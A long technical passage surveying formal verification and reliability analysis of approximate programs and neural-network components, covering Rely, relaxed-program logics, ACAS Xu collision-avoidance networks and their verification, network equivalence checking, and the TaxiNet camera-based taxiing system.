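If n operations fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. A routine of 1,000 operations, each correct with probability 0.999999, runs without a fault with probability 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.999. This probability falls to 0.37 for a million operations and 0.00005 for ten million.

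The result is correct at least as often as Rely's bound, because a fault can be harmless and Rely counts every fault as an error. Counting faults this way makes the bounds pessimistic, but it also lets the analysis work without information about which inputs the program will receive.

The analysis starts at the return statement and works backwards. Suppose f calculates z = x +. y and returns z, with all three variables in unreliable memory, and write r for 1 − 10⁻⁷. Returning z takes one read, so the result's reliability is at least r × R(z). Calculating z takes one addition and two more reads, so R(z) is at least r³ × R(x, y). The condition to check is then

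0.99 × R(x, y) ≤ r⁴ × R(x, y),

which holds because r⁴ is about 0.9999996. Where a program branches, the specification has to hold for the less reliable branch. The analysis also counts the operations in the comparison that selects the branch, since a fault there can send the program the wrong way.

For a loop, the programmer can state a maximum number of iterations, and the analysis treats the loop as that many copies of its body. Without a maximum, the reliability of a value that the loop keeps updating could fall arbitrarily close to zero. Rely therefore sets the reliability to zero for any variable that depends on unreliable operations in the loop.

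A better bound is possible if long runs are improbable. *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (2020) derives one for a random walk that has no fixed maximum length and fails with probability 10⁻⁷ in each iteration. If such a loop takes 1,000 iterations on average, the chance of a fault is at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 10,000. But someone has to supply or prove the average, which Rely does not require.

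### Six small programs

The main example in the Rely paper is `search_ref`, a function adapted from a video encoder. Encoders save space by describing a block of pixels in terms of a similar block in an earlier frame. This function compares a block of 16 × 16 pixels with 20 candidates and returns the number of the most similar one. Each comparison takes 2,564 unreliable operations, about ten per pixel, so the function performs 51,280 in all. Its reliability is at least

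(1 − 10⁻⁷)^51,280 ≈ 0.994885,

which is enough for a specification of 0.99.

A fault could still make the function return the number of a block that does not exist. To prevent this, the programmer can keep the result in reliable memory and initialize it to 0. Its only other values come from an exact loop counter, so it is always a valid block number. Rely's design also combines exact and probabilistic guarantees, because it assumes that the hardware always fetches instructions and checks array bounds correctly.

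Carbin and colleagues analysed six programs.

| Program | What it calculates | Lines of code | Analysis time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| newton | a root of a function, by Newton's method | 21 | 8 |
| secant | a root of a function, by the secant method | 30 | 7 |
| coord | Cartesian coordinates from polar ones | 36 | 19 |
| search_ref | the most similar block of pixels | 37 | 348 |
| matvec | the product of a matrix and a vector | 32 | 110 |
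| hadamard | the difference between two 4 × 4 blocks of pixels | 87 | 18 |

The analysis is fast because it discards any condition that another one implies. According to the 2016 version of the paper, this reduces the conditions for `search_ref` from 36,205 to 3.

Rely can check whether a function meets a target of 0.99 but cannot show that 0.99 is good enough. To find a suitable target, Carbin and colleagues modified the encoder so that `search_ref` returned the worst possible block with a chosen probability, and encoded 17 high-definition videos. A score that combines picture quality and file size fell by 4.1% on average when the function was right 90% of the time, by 0.9% at 98% and by 0.4% at 99%. A developer who can accept a loss of 1% could therefore choose 0.98, though only the experiment on these sample videos supports that choice.

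Newton's method allows a different approach, because its answers are easy to check. The program substitutes the root it found into the function and checks whether the result is close to zero. If not, it repeats the calculation with an exact version. Carbin and colleagues assume that the exact version takes 40% longer than the unreliable one. They project that, with a reliability of 0.99, the checked program would be 1.32 times as fast as the exact version.

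These results are for short programs, with failure rates taken from the hardware literature and errors simulated in software. The product rule makes a specification harder to meet as a computation gets longer. If each unreliable operation fails with probability 10⁻⁷, a program can execute only about 100,000 of them and still meet a reliability specification of 0.99.

### Relating an exact run to an approximate one

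*Proving Acceptability Properties of Relaxed Nondeterministic Approximate Programs* (Carbin, Kim and colleagues, 2012), published a year before Rely, presents a logic for approximate programs that uses no probabilities. The logic compares an original run of a program with a relaxed run of the same program. A `relax` statement lets the relaxed run give the named variables any values that satisfy a stated condition, while the original run leaves them unchanged. A `relate` statement gives a relation that must hold between the two runs whenever they reach it.

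One of their examples searches a column of a matrix for its largest entry. The matrix is in approximate memory, so each entry may be wrong by up to e when the program reads it. The `relate` statement requires the largest values found by the original and relaxed runs to differ by at most e, and the proof shows that this holds after every iteration. The runs may still choose different rows. Suppose the column contains 5.0 and 5.1, and e is 0.2. The relaxed run may read these as 5.15 and 4.95 and choose the first row, while the original run chooses the second. The two maxima, 5.15 and 5.1, differ by only 0.05.

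The other two examples are a search engine and a simulation of water. When the search engine is busy, it may show fewer results, but it must show at least ten if the original run would have. The water simulation saves time by omitting the locks that stop parallel processes from interfering with each other's updates. Carbin and colleagues model this by letting the affected numbers take any value, and prove only that the program never writes outside an array. The proof does not cover the simulation's accuracy. Each of the three proofs took between 310 and 330 lines in the proof assistant Coq.

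Like retrenchment, the logic compares an ideal model with a realistic one through a predicate that mentions both. The search engine's `relate` statement also has the "or" of a retrenchment, since either both runs show the same number of results, below ten, or both show at least ten. But a retrenchment step that uses the concession can leave the two models unrelated, whereas the relation in a `relate` statement must hold every time. If it might fail, the developer has to write a weaker one.

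This strictness preserves the theorem that if the original run finishes without violating an assertion or an assumption, every relaxed run that finishes also violates none. The two runs may take different branches for a while, much like the holes in a punctured simulation. While they differ, the developer has to reason about each run separately and cannot use `relate` statements, but can establish a relation again where the paths rejoin.

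Carbin and colleagues also apply refinement in an unusual direction. They require the original run to be one of the possible relaxed runs, so the exact program refines the relaxed one. This doesn't help the customer, because the customer receives the relaxed program, which has the extra behaviours. The assurance has to come from the `relate` statements and assertions, and someone must judge whether these are strong enough, as with concessions in retrenchment.

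### Later tools and fault models

Both lines of work have continued. The 2016 paper describes Chisel, a successor to Rely that lets developers limit the size of errors as well as their frequency. Chisel also chooses which operations to run on unreliable hardware so that the program saves the most energy within those limits. In *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability*, Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi (2018) add failure probabilities instead of multiplying reliabilities, which is valid even when failures are not independent. They apply the method mainly to randomised algorithms, but also to an example from approximate computing. *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs* (2024) applies a related analysis to C-like programs and calculates a reliability for each variable at each point in the program.

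The logic for relaxed programs led to Leto, which Boston, Gong and Carbin (2018) present in *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models*. Leto automatically checks relations between exact and faulty runs, and its users can program the fault model. One model allows at most one fault in a run, so whether an operation can fail depends on whether a fault has already occurred. Another describes Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading nearby rows.

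Boston and colleagues used Leto on algorithms that recover from errors. The Jacobi method, for instance, solves a set of equations step by step, and after an error it only needs extra steps to reach the solution. The number of extra steps grows with the logarithm of the error, so proving a bound on the error also gives a bound on the delay.

Compilers and circuit designers now automate much of the choice of where to approximate. *Integrating Approximate Logic Synthesis into Approximate High-Level Synthesis* (2026) describes a way to generate simplified circuits within a given error bound, with an average hardware cost 11% lower than that of earlier methods. Errors in these circuits come from having fewer gates rather than too little voltage, so inputs that produce a wrong answer produce the same one every time.

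### Random faults and repeated mistakes

Rely's multiplication of reliabilities is valid if each operation fails with probability at most p, whatever its inputs, given that every earlier operation was correct. A run of n operations then has no faults with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ.

A simplified circuit can violate this condition. Suppose a multiplier is wrong for one pair of numbers in a million, and a program multiplies the same pair 1,000 times. With random faults at the same rate, all 1,000 products would be correct with probability 0.999. With the simplified multiplier, the products are either all correct or all wrong, depending on the pair.

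A trained network is usually like the simplified multiplier, since it misreads the same images every time. The two kinds of guarantee look alike but differ in what is random:

- Rely: for every input x, Pr[the result for x is correct] ≥ 0.99, where the hardware faults are random.
- Trained network: Pr[the result for x is correct] ≥ 0.99, where x is a random draw from the operating distribution.

If the hardware model is right, a Rely program meets its bound on every input. A network that meets the second bound may still fail every time on a particular input, and someone who knows that input can deliberately make it fail.

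Repetition also helps only against random faults. If a program is wrong once in 1,000 runs, taking the majority result of three independent runs reduces the failure rate to about three in a million. Running the same network three times on the same image doesn't correct an error, because the network gives the same answer each time.

Errors on similar inputs often occur together too. Suppose a network misreads one camera frame in 1,000, and the system around it can tolerate up to nine wrong frames in a row. If errors were independent, the chance that ten given frames were all wrong would be 10⁻³⁰. But if the cause is glare that lasts for several seconds, one wrong frame makes the next nine likely to be wrong, and the chance could be close to one in 1,000.

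Clustering helps because engineers can search for the clusters. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) does this for ordinary deterministic programs. The paper's tool, DiSE, bounds a program's failure rate by dividing the inputs into regions according to the program's branches. Where it can, it proves that the program behaves the same way throughout a region, and it tests random inputs only in the remaining regions.

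Their example is a safety monitor that can fail only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of those it receives. A single proof covers the other 99.43%. Suppose 1,000 random tests on inputs of 50 or more show no failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate for those inputs is at most 0.003 at 95% confidence, so the overall rate is at most 0.003 × 0.0057, or about 0.000017. Ordinary testing would need about 175,000 tests without a failure to reach the same bound. In Ray and Thakkar's experiments on programs with rare, concentrated failures, DiSE needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling.

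The method requires knowing the operating distribution, and DiSE also requires integer inputs that vary independently. Neighbouring pixels in a camera image do not vary independently, so DiSE cannot currently handle a vision network.

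## ACAS Xu: a neural network in place of a collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) when to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). Its advice came from a precomputed table that was too large for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate an early version of the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory could send the ownship towards the intruder.

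Few learned components have a specification as exact as this table, which gives one answer for each situation. Anyone who has the table can run a network on the same situation and measure how much its output differs from the table's answer.

### From a table to 45 networks

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table and the neural network that replaces it. Seven variables define an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

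The table has a score for each advisory at each of 120 million points, or 600 million numbers in total. The system looks up the point nearest to the current situation and issues the advisory with the highest score. The original table took hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it to just over 2 gigabytes, which was still too much for certified aircraft computers. Older aircraft computers have no formal storage limit, but Julian and colleagues judged that a version under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

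A single large network needed only 2.4 megabytes. Its scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.923, while the table's scores have a standard deviation of about 18. It gave a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of the points, or about 2.4 million. Every point has equal weight in this percentage, however often aircraft encounter it.

The two best scores at a point are often close together, so even a small error in the scores can change the advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a larger penalty for underestimating the score of the best advisory or overestimating the scores of the others. At points where the table advises a turn, this raised the network's agreement with the table from 72–74% to 90–94%. The error rate can therefore be 2% overall but much higher when the aircraft has to turn.

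The large network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network ran at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. Julian and colleagues then simulated 10 million encounters with noisy sensors.

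| | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67% | 57% | 65% |
| Encounters in which the advised turn changes direction | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

The first set of networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty of at least 15 points that the table applies to "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are on course to pass close to each other. The penalty starts abruptly, which a small network cannot reproduce well. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code apply it to the network's output. They also trained the networks on the table's advice with the system's in-flight adjustments already applied.

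The final networks were about as safe as the table on average and did better in some encounters. In one, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision that the table did not prevent. Julian and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's smoother transitions between points. A deviation from this specification is therefore not always a fault.

### What verification proved about the networks

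Simulation covers only the encounters that someone tries. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved statements about every input in a given range, for 45 prototype networks with 300 hidden units each. These networks are slightly larger than the small ones in Julian and colleagues' simulations, so the figures above may not apply to them exactly.

Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. For any fixed combination of units receiving positive numbers, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily letting units break the ReLU rule and repairing them one at a time. It splits the problem into cases only when repeated repairs of the same unit fail. If it exhausts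 the search without finding a violation, the property holds.

Two of the ten properties they checked were:

- Property 3: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network never outputs "clear of conflict".
- Property 8: if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network outputs either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again.

Property 3 held for all 42 networks tested, after about eight hours of computing. Property 8 failed on the one network it concerned. The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the table, confirming a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed. Of the other eight properties, five held on every network tested. One held on 41 networks and was undecided on four, and one was undecided on its only network. The last failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged these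 failures acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

These properties became a standard test for verification tools. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists 186 ACAS Xu problems and reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, with some runs never finishing. A more recent method, described in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property. If a property is known to fail for some inputs, these bounds are more useful than another counterexample.

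A proof about a network's equations may not cover the program on the aircraft, because computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues could not rule out rounding errors in their own calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the deployed network needs a separate definition of correctness, since its output depends on the hardware and software that run it.

### Following the aircraft through an encounter

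Property 3 guarantees a turn, but not that the turn avoids the intruder. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the networks prevent collisions when run in a closed loop with the moving aircraft.

They made the problem as easy as they could for the networks by assuming perfect sensors and an ownship that follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, outside the system's range.

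Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small boxes. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each box, calculate which states one second earlier lead into it, given the advisory in force.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, rounded to a grid, and keep the ones for which the output is that advisory.
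4. Repeat until no states are left or the aircraft are far enough apart to be at the start of an encounter.

If no box leads back to a starting state, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one does, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. When the replay doesn't end in a collision, they make the grid finer and try again. The method only needs to run the networks, so their internal structure doesn't matter.

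The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, both aircraft are at the same altitude, with the ownship flying at 114 feet per second and the intruder approaching from behind at 1,100. The ownship has already moved out of the intruder's path. The networks output "clear of conflict" for seven seconds. Then, with the aircraft more than 54,000 feet apart, the networks output "weak right" 47 times in a row, followed by a mixture of weak and strong right turns. The ownship turns almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and after 61 seconds the aircraft are 254 feet apart. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight.

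Random testing could easily have missed such cases. Bak and Tran also simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain none. By the 3/n rule, a batch with no collisions supports a failure rate of at most two in a million at 95% confidence. That bound would be correct here, even though there are encounters in which the system always fails.

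Bak and Tran did prove that the system with rounded inputs has no collisions when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million boxes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. They found a collision in the original system too, at a speed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

### Why small errors were not enough

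The networks' scores were close to the table's at most points, but the outcome of an encounter depends on a long series of advisories. Each advisory is a choice among five options, so a tiny change in the scores can replace one turn with another. One second of an unnecessary weak turn changes the ownship's heading by 1.5 degrees. If no later advisory corrects this, an aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second is about 1,570 feet off its original course a minute later, which is three times the radius that defines a near-collision.

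The cart with a stable controller corrected its own errors because the controller moved it towards the dock from every position. Nothing similar brings an aircraft back to the course it would have followed under the table's advice. The previous advisory also determines which of the 45 networks runs next, and the networks are biased towards repeating that advisory, which can prolong a mistaken turn.

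The average error is a poor guide to the error in a single encounter. Julian and colleagues averaged over all the points in the table, but an encounter visits about one state per second, and each state depends on the advisories before it. The error may be large in exactly those states.

The table might also be at fault. Bak and Tran did not run it on their encounters, so they did not show that compression caused the collisions. In one case, the ownship is so slow that it is hit even though the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help. In another case, the advice switches from left to right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range.

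### The replacement as a retrenchment

A retrenchment can show precisely which part of the safety argument was missing. The one below is an original illustration, not a published example. Both models describe the two aircraft, and each step lasts one second. The abstract model takes its advisory from the table, and the concrete model takes it from the networks. Let e be the largest difference between a network's score and the table's, for any advisory in any state that the within relation allows.

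| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Retrieve relation | both models are in the same state, including the previous advisory |
| Within relation | the distance and speeds are in the range the system was designed for, and the networks can reach this state from the start of an encounter |
| Output relation | the two advisories are the same |
| Concession, clause 1 | the table's score for the network's advisory is at most 2e below its best score |
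| Concession, clause 2 | after the step, the ownship's headings in the two models differ by at most 6 degrees and its positions by at most 63 feet |
| Concession, clause 3 | from the new concrete state, the networks' later advisories prevent a near mid-air collision |

Clause 1 follows from the definition of e. Suppose the table's best advisory is a and the network's is b. The network may overestimate b and underestimate a by up to e each. It ranks b at least as high as a, so the table's score for b is at most 2e below its score for a. Clause 2 follows from the turn rates, since the largest disagreement is between a strong left and a strong right turn at 1,200 feet per second.

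An engineer can find e without simulating a flight, by running the networks at every point in the table and bounding their outputs between those points. The result may be far larger than the average error of 0.923, because where the table's score jumps by 15 points, a continuous network must be wrong by at least 7.5 on one side of the jump. This is another reason to compute the penalty in ordinary code.

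Nobody could fill in clause 3 before the closed-loop analysis, because it concerns the rest of the encounter, which neither score errors nor the ten properties describe. Bak and Tran's encounters show that clause 3 can't always be true unless the table itself is unsafe. If the table would give the same advisories as the network throughout one of these encounters, the concession never applies and the specification leads to the collision. If the table would give a different advisory at some step, clause 3 is false at that step and the proof fails.

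An engineer could restrict the within relation to fast aircraft and round the inputs to the grid that Bak and Tran use. Bak and Tran's proof would then establish clause 3, but the retrenchment would no longer cover slower aircraft.

Because the table is finite, the system could also remove most of the concession by rounding each situation to the nearest point, as the table does, and storing the correct advisory for the 2.4 million points where the large network is wrong. At four bytes each, these exceptions would take about 10 megabytes. The result would refine the table exactly if the sensors were perfect. Because they are imperfect, the real system averages the scores of several possible states, so errors in the scores could still change the advice. An exact copy of the table would also reproduce any collisions that the table causes.

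### Proving that two networks agree

Engineers often compress a network that they have already tested, for example by removing some of its connections (pruning). They may then want to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, study two definitions of agreement between networks f₁ and f₂ on a set of inputs X:

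- ε-equivalence: for every x in X, the outputs f₁(x) and f₂(x) differ by less than ε.
- Top-1 equivalence: for every x in X, f₁ and f₂ give the highest score to the same option.

Two networks can produce similar scores without agreeing on the top choice, and the reverse is also possible. If one network scores two options 5.0 and 4.9, and the other scores them 4.9 and 5.0, each score differs by only 0.1 but the top choices differ. If every score changes by at most ε, the top choice is certain to stay the same only when it leads the next option by more than 2ε.

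To prove ε-equivalence, differential verification tracks the difference between two networks through both of them, one layer at a time. If the final bound is too loose, the tool divides the input region and tries again on each part. Calculating each network's possible outputs separately and comparing the ranges is simpler, but it gives poor results even for two identical networks. If their output can be anything from 0 to 1, the ranges alone allow a difference of 1, although the real difference is always 0. With differential verification, the difference for identical networks starts at 0 and stays there.

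Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, compared ACAS Xu networks with pruned versions of the same networks, which were sometimes trained further after pruning. It proved ε-equivalence in 150 problems and found counterexamples in 153. A leading general-purpose verifier proved ε-equivalence in 121 and found counterexamples in 150. On problems that both could solve, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times as fast.

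Tracking the difference did not help with top-1 equivalence, which matters more for a system that issues advisories. Teuber and colleagues also note that top-1 equivalence is usually false over a large input region, because pruning almost always changes some decisions. They therefore propose a weaker property for classifiers, which requires the same top choice only where the original network's confidence is at least δ. With δ = 0.9, the top score must lead every other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so changing each score by less than 1.1 cannot alter the choice. The threshold works like a within relation because it excludes inputs on which the original network was unsure. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved this property in 77 cases, compared with 18 for the general-purpose tool.

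Newer work extends these methods in several directions:

- *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) compares a network with a known mathematical function, and either proves that they stay within ε of each other over a whole region or finds an input where they do not.
- *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network for its compressed version. This works better when compression stores the numbers less precisely than when it removes connections.
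- *SimCert* (2026) certifies that a compressed network probably behaves like the original, instead of requiring agreement on every input.
- Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, compare a network with itself on two similar inputs, to show that a small change in the input never changes the output much.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove this last kind of property only for small networks. Fukuda and colleagues' tool tracks the difference between the two runs at each unit and splits the problem according to whether that difference is positive or negative. They tested it on 817 problems, including some on ACAS Xu networks and image classifiers, and it solved more of them than earlier tools did. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts the method behind VeryDiff to the same question.

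Current proofs for much larger models are narrower. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether two software frameworks implement the same model correctly. Both versions have the same learned behaviour, so the check finds programming mistakes but not the changes that pruning or retraining would cause.

### A tolerance for a trained controller

Attala's doctoral thesis, *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (University of York, 2023), connects a trained network to a formal development more directly. RoboChart is a language for designing robot software. Attala defines a relation called conformance, written Q conf(ε) P, between a network Q and the specified controller P that it replaces. The relation holds if Q refines P when each output value may differ by less than ε. The inputs must be identical, and the outputs must occur in the same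 order and on the same channels. If the specified controller sends 4.0 to a motor and ε is 0.1, the network may send 3.95 but not 4.2, and it may not skip the message.

In the thesis, the engineer chooses ε according to what the system needs. The controller must read all its inputs before producing any outputs, and it must not keep any state between cycles.

Attala's example is a two-wheeled Segway robot. The original controller multiplies the error in the robot's angle by one constant and the change in that error by another, then adds the results. To prove conformance, an engineer divides the range of each input into intervals and uses Marabou, a network verifier, to search every combination of intervals for an output that is wrong by ε or more. If Marabou finds one, the engineer can retrain the network using the input that produced it. Once conformance is proved, a property proved for the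 original controller, such as "the motor speed equals the angle times a constant", holds for the network with a tolerance of ε.

If a controller exactly refines the original specification and a network conforms to that controller, the network also conforms to the specification, with the same ε. An engineer can therefore finish the exact steps first and make the approximate one last, much as Boiten and Derrick recommend. With two approximate steps, the errors can add up to 2ε. Attala notes that conformance is not compositional in general, so replacing several parts of a system with conforming networks may require a new proof for the whole system.

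A tolerance suits the Segway better than ACAS Xu, because a small change in motor speed usually has a small effect, while turning left instead of right is not a small error. Even for the Segway, the proof covers only the commands sent to the motors. Whether the robot stays upright also depends on how it moves and on whether its closed loop is stable enough to absorb an error of ε every cycle. Conformance also requires an exact controller for comparison, and there usually isn't one for a network that steers by camera images.

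## TaxiNet: a network that guides an aircraft from camera images

TaxiNet is a neural network from Boeing's experimental system for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. It takes a 360 × 200 pixel colour image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between the line and the aircraft's heading. A controller uses these two estimates to steer.

The ACAS Xu networks were trained to imitate a table, but TaxiNet has no such reference. Nobody knows how to write a specification over pixels, because it would have to give the right answer for every possible image, and each image consists of 216,000 numbers. Shadows, skid marks and changes in the light alter thousands of these numbers even when the aircraft's position stays the same.

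The requirement on the aircraft is easy to state: it must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction. This requirement concerns the aircraft's true position, but the network receives only camera images. The same position can produce many different images, so any safety argument has to cover the camera as well as the network.

Some researchers train another network to generate an image for each position, then verify both networks together. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that did this for taxiing, after dividing the starting positions into 128 × 128 cells. Such a proof covers only the generated images, so someone still has to measure how closely they resemble real camera images.

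### A table in place of the camera and the network

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) use a confusion table instead of modelling images. They took 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often TaxiNet reported each state for each true state. The table's entries for heading are below, where "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of the line.

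| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

A similar table covers the distance from the line, in five bands. The tables replace the camera and the network, and simple models represent the controller and the aircraft's motion. Together they form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. PRISM, a program that analyses such models, can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, and the size of the network does not affect this calculation.

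In a smaller example with invented numbers, the aircraft can be at the left, centre or right of the taxiway.

| True position | Reported left | Reported centre | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Centre | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The controller moves the aircraft one place to the right if the network outputs "left", one place to the left if it outputs "right", and otherwise keeps it where it is. The aircraft leaves the taxiway if it moves left from the left position or right from the right position.

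The aircraft starts in the centre. After one step it is still there with probability 0.90, and on the left or right with probability 0.05 each. The probabilities after two steps are:

- Centre: 0.90 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.89.
- Left: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0525, and the same for right.
- Off the taxiway: 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005.

The network is wrong about a centred aircraft 10% of the time, but the aircraft leaves the taxiway within two steps only 0.5% of the time, because that takes two errors in the same direction.

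### Failure probabilities and a run-time check

In the real study, the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight along it. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities but don't give the numerical values. A hand calculation from their tables and code gives approximate values for the first three moves.

| | Without run-time check | With run-time check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
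| Turns too far from the line's direction | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The heading table suggests how these failures happen. TaxiNet reports 30% of straight headings as left, and the controller responds by turning right. The aircraft is then heading right, which TaxiNet recognises only about half the time. In 11% of cases it reports "left" again, and the controller may turn the aircraft further right.

The run-time check detects patterns inside the network that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. About 82% of the images pass. When an image fails, the system takes another. After a set number of failures in a row, it hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot. The check roughly halves both risks because the network is more accurate on the images that pass.

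The percentages in the table are estimates from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the failure probabilities. For the same three moves, the plotted intervals stay below about 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far. FACT could not analyze longer runs within two hours, although PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a run ten times as long.

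These intervals leave out any confusion that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet reported none of the 2,101 left headings as right, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give every entry an upper limit above zero. They choose the intervals so that, with a stated confidence, every interval contains its true rate.

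### Which errors are harmless?

Many wrong reports do not endanger the aircraft. Păsăreanu's talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* gives an example on a coarser grid, with three positions and three headings. If the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right, it must turn left. Three of the nine possible reports make the controller do so:

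- right of the line, heading right (correct)
- right of the line, heading straight
- on the line, heading right

The other six lead to a violation. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives TaxiNet's error rates on this grid. If errors in position and heading are independent, TaxiNet gives the correct report in this state only 31% of the time, but it gives one of the three safe reports 74% of the time. A specification that allowed only correct reports would be much stricter than safety requires.

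Finding the safe reports requires no data about the network, because the analysis allows for any report the network could make. An engineer can also turn the result into a monitor that uses only the network's reports and stops the aircraft after a forbidden sequence of them. The monitor keeps the aircraft safe even in weather nobody has tested, but it may stop the aircraft often.

A perception contract applies the same idea to continuous measurements. For each true state, it gives a set of reports. The network's report must always lie in that set, and the system must stay safe whichever report from the set it receives. Unlike Attala's conformance relation for the Segway, which used a single tolerance for all inputs, a perception contract can allow large errors in one state and almost none in another.

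Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, construct such sets for a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane. They divide the car's positions and headings into cells and do the following for each one:

1. Fit a linear formula that predicts the network's typical report from the true state. This allows for any consistent bias.
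2. Find the largest error around that prediction for which the controller still never increases the car's deviation from its path.
3. Run the network on simulated images and count how many of its reports stay within that limit.

The second step is a proof, which a program-checking tool confirms for the controller's code, and the third is a measurement. With 160 cells, several had more than 90% of their reports within the limit. With 40 larger cells, the shares were lower because each limit has to suit the worst state in its cell. Testing on one type of road instead of three raised the shares.

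The shares were very low in a band of cells through the centre of the lane. A car that is driving perfectly can only get worse, so the rule in step 2 leaves almost no room for error there. Hsieh and colleagues consider the low shares fairly harmless in the centre itself. Elsewhere in the band, the car's position and heading errors cancel out in the formula that measures its deviation, and the researchers attribute the low shares to the rule rather than the network. They found the same pattern for a farm robot that drives between rows of maize and tobacco.

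A share of 90% does not mean that the car is safe 90% of the time, because a report outside the limit may be harmless, and a long drive includes thousands of reports that could each fall outside it. Hsieh and colleagues also warn that their test images were spread evenly over each cell, as images from real driving would not be. In the later published version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues present the method as practical because they expect full formal verification of perception to remain difficult.

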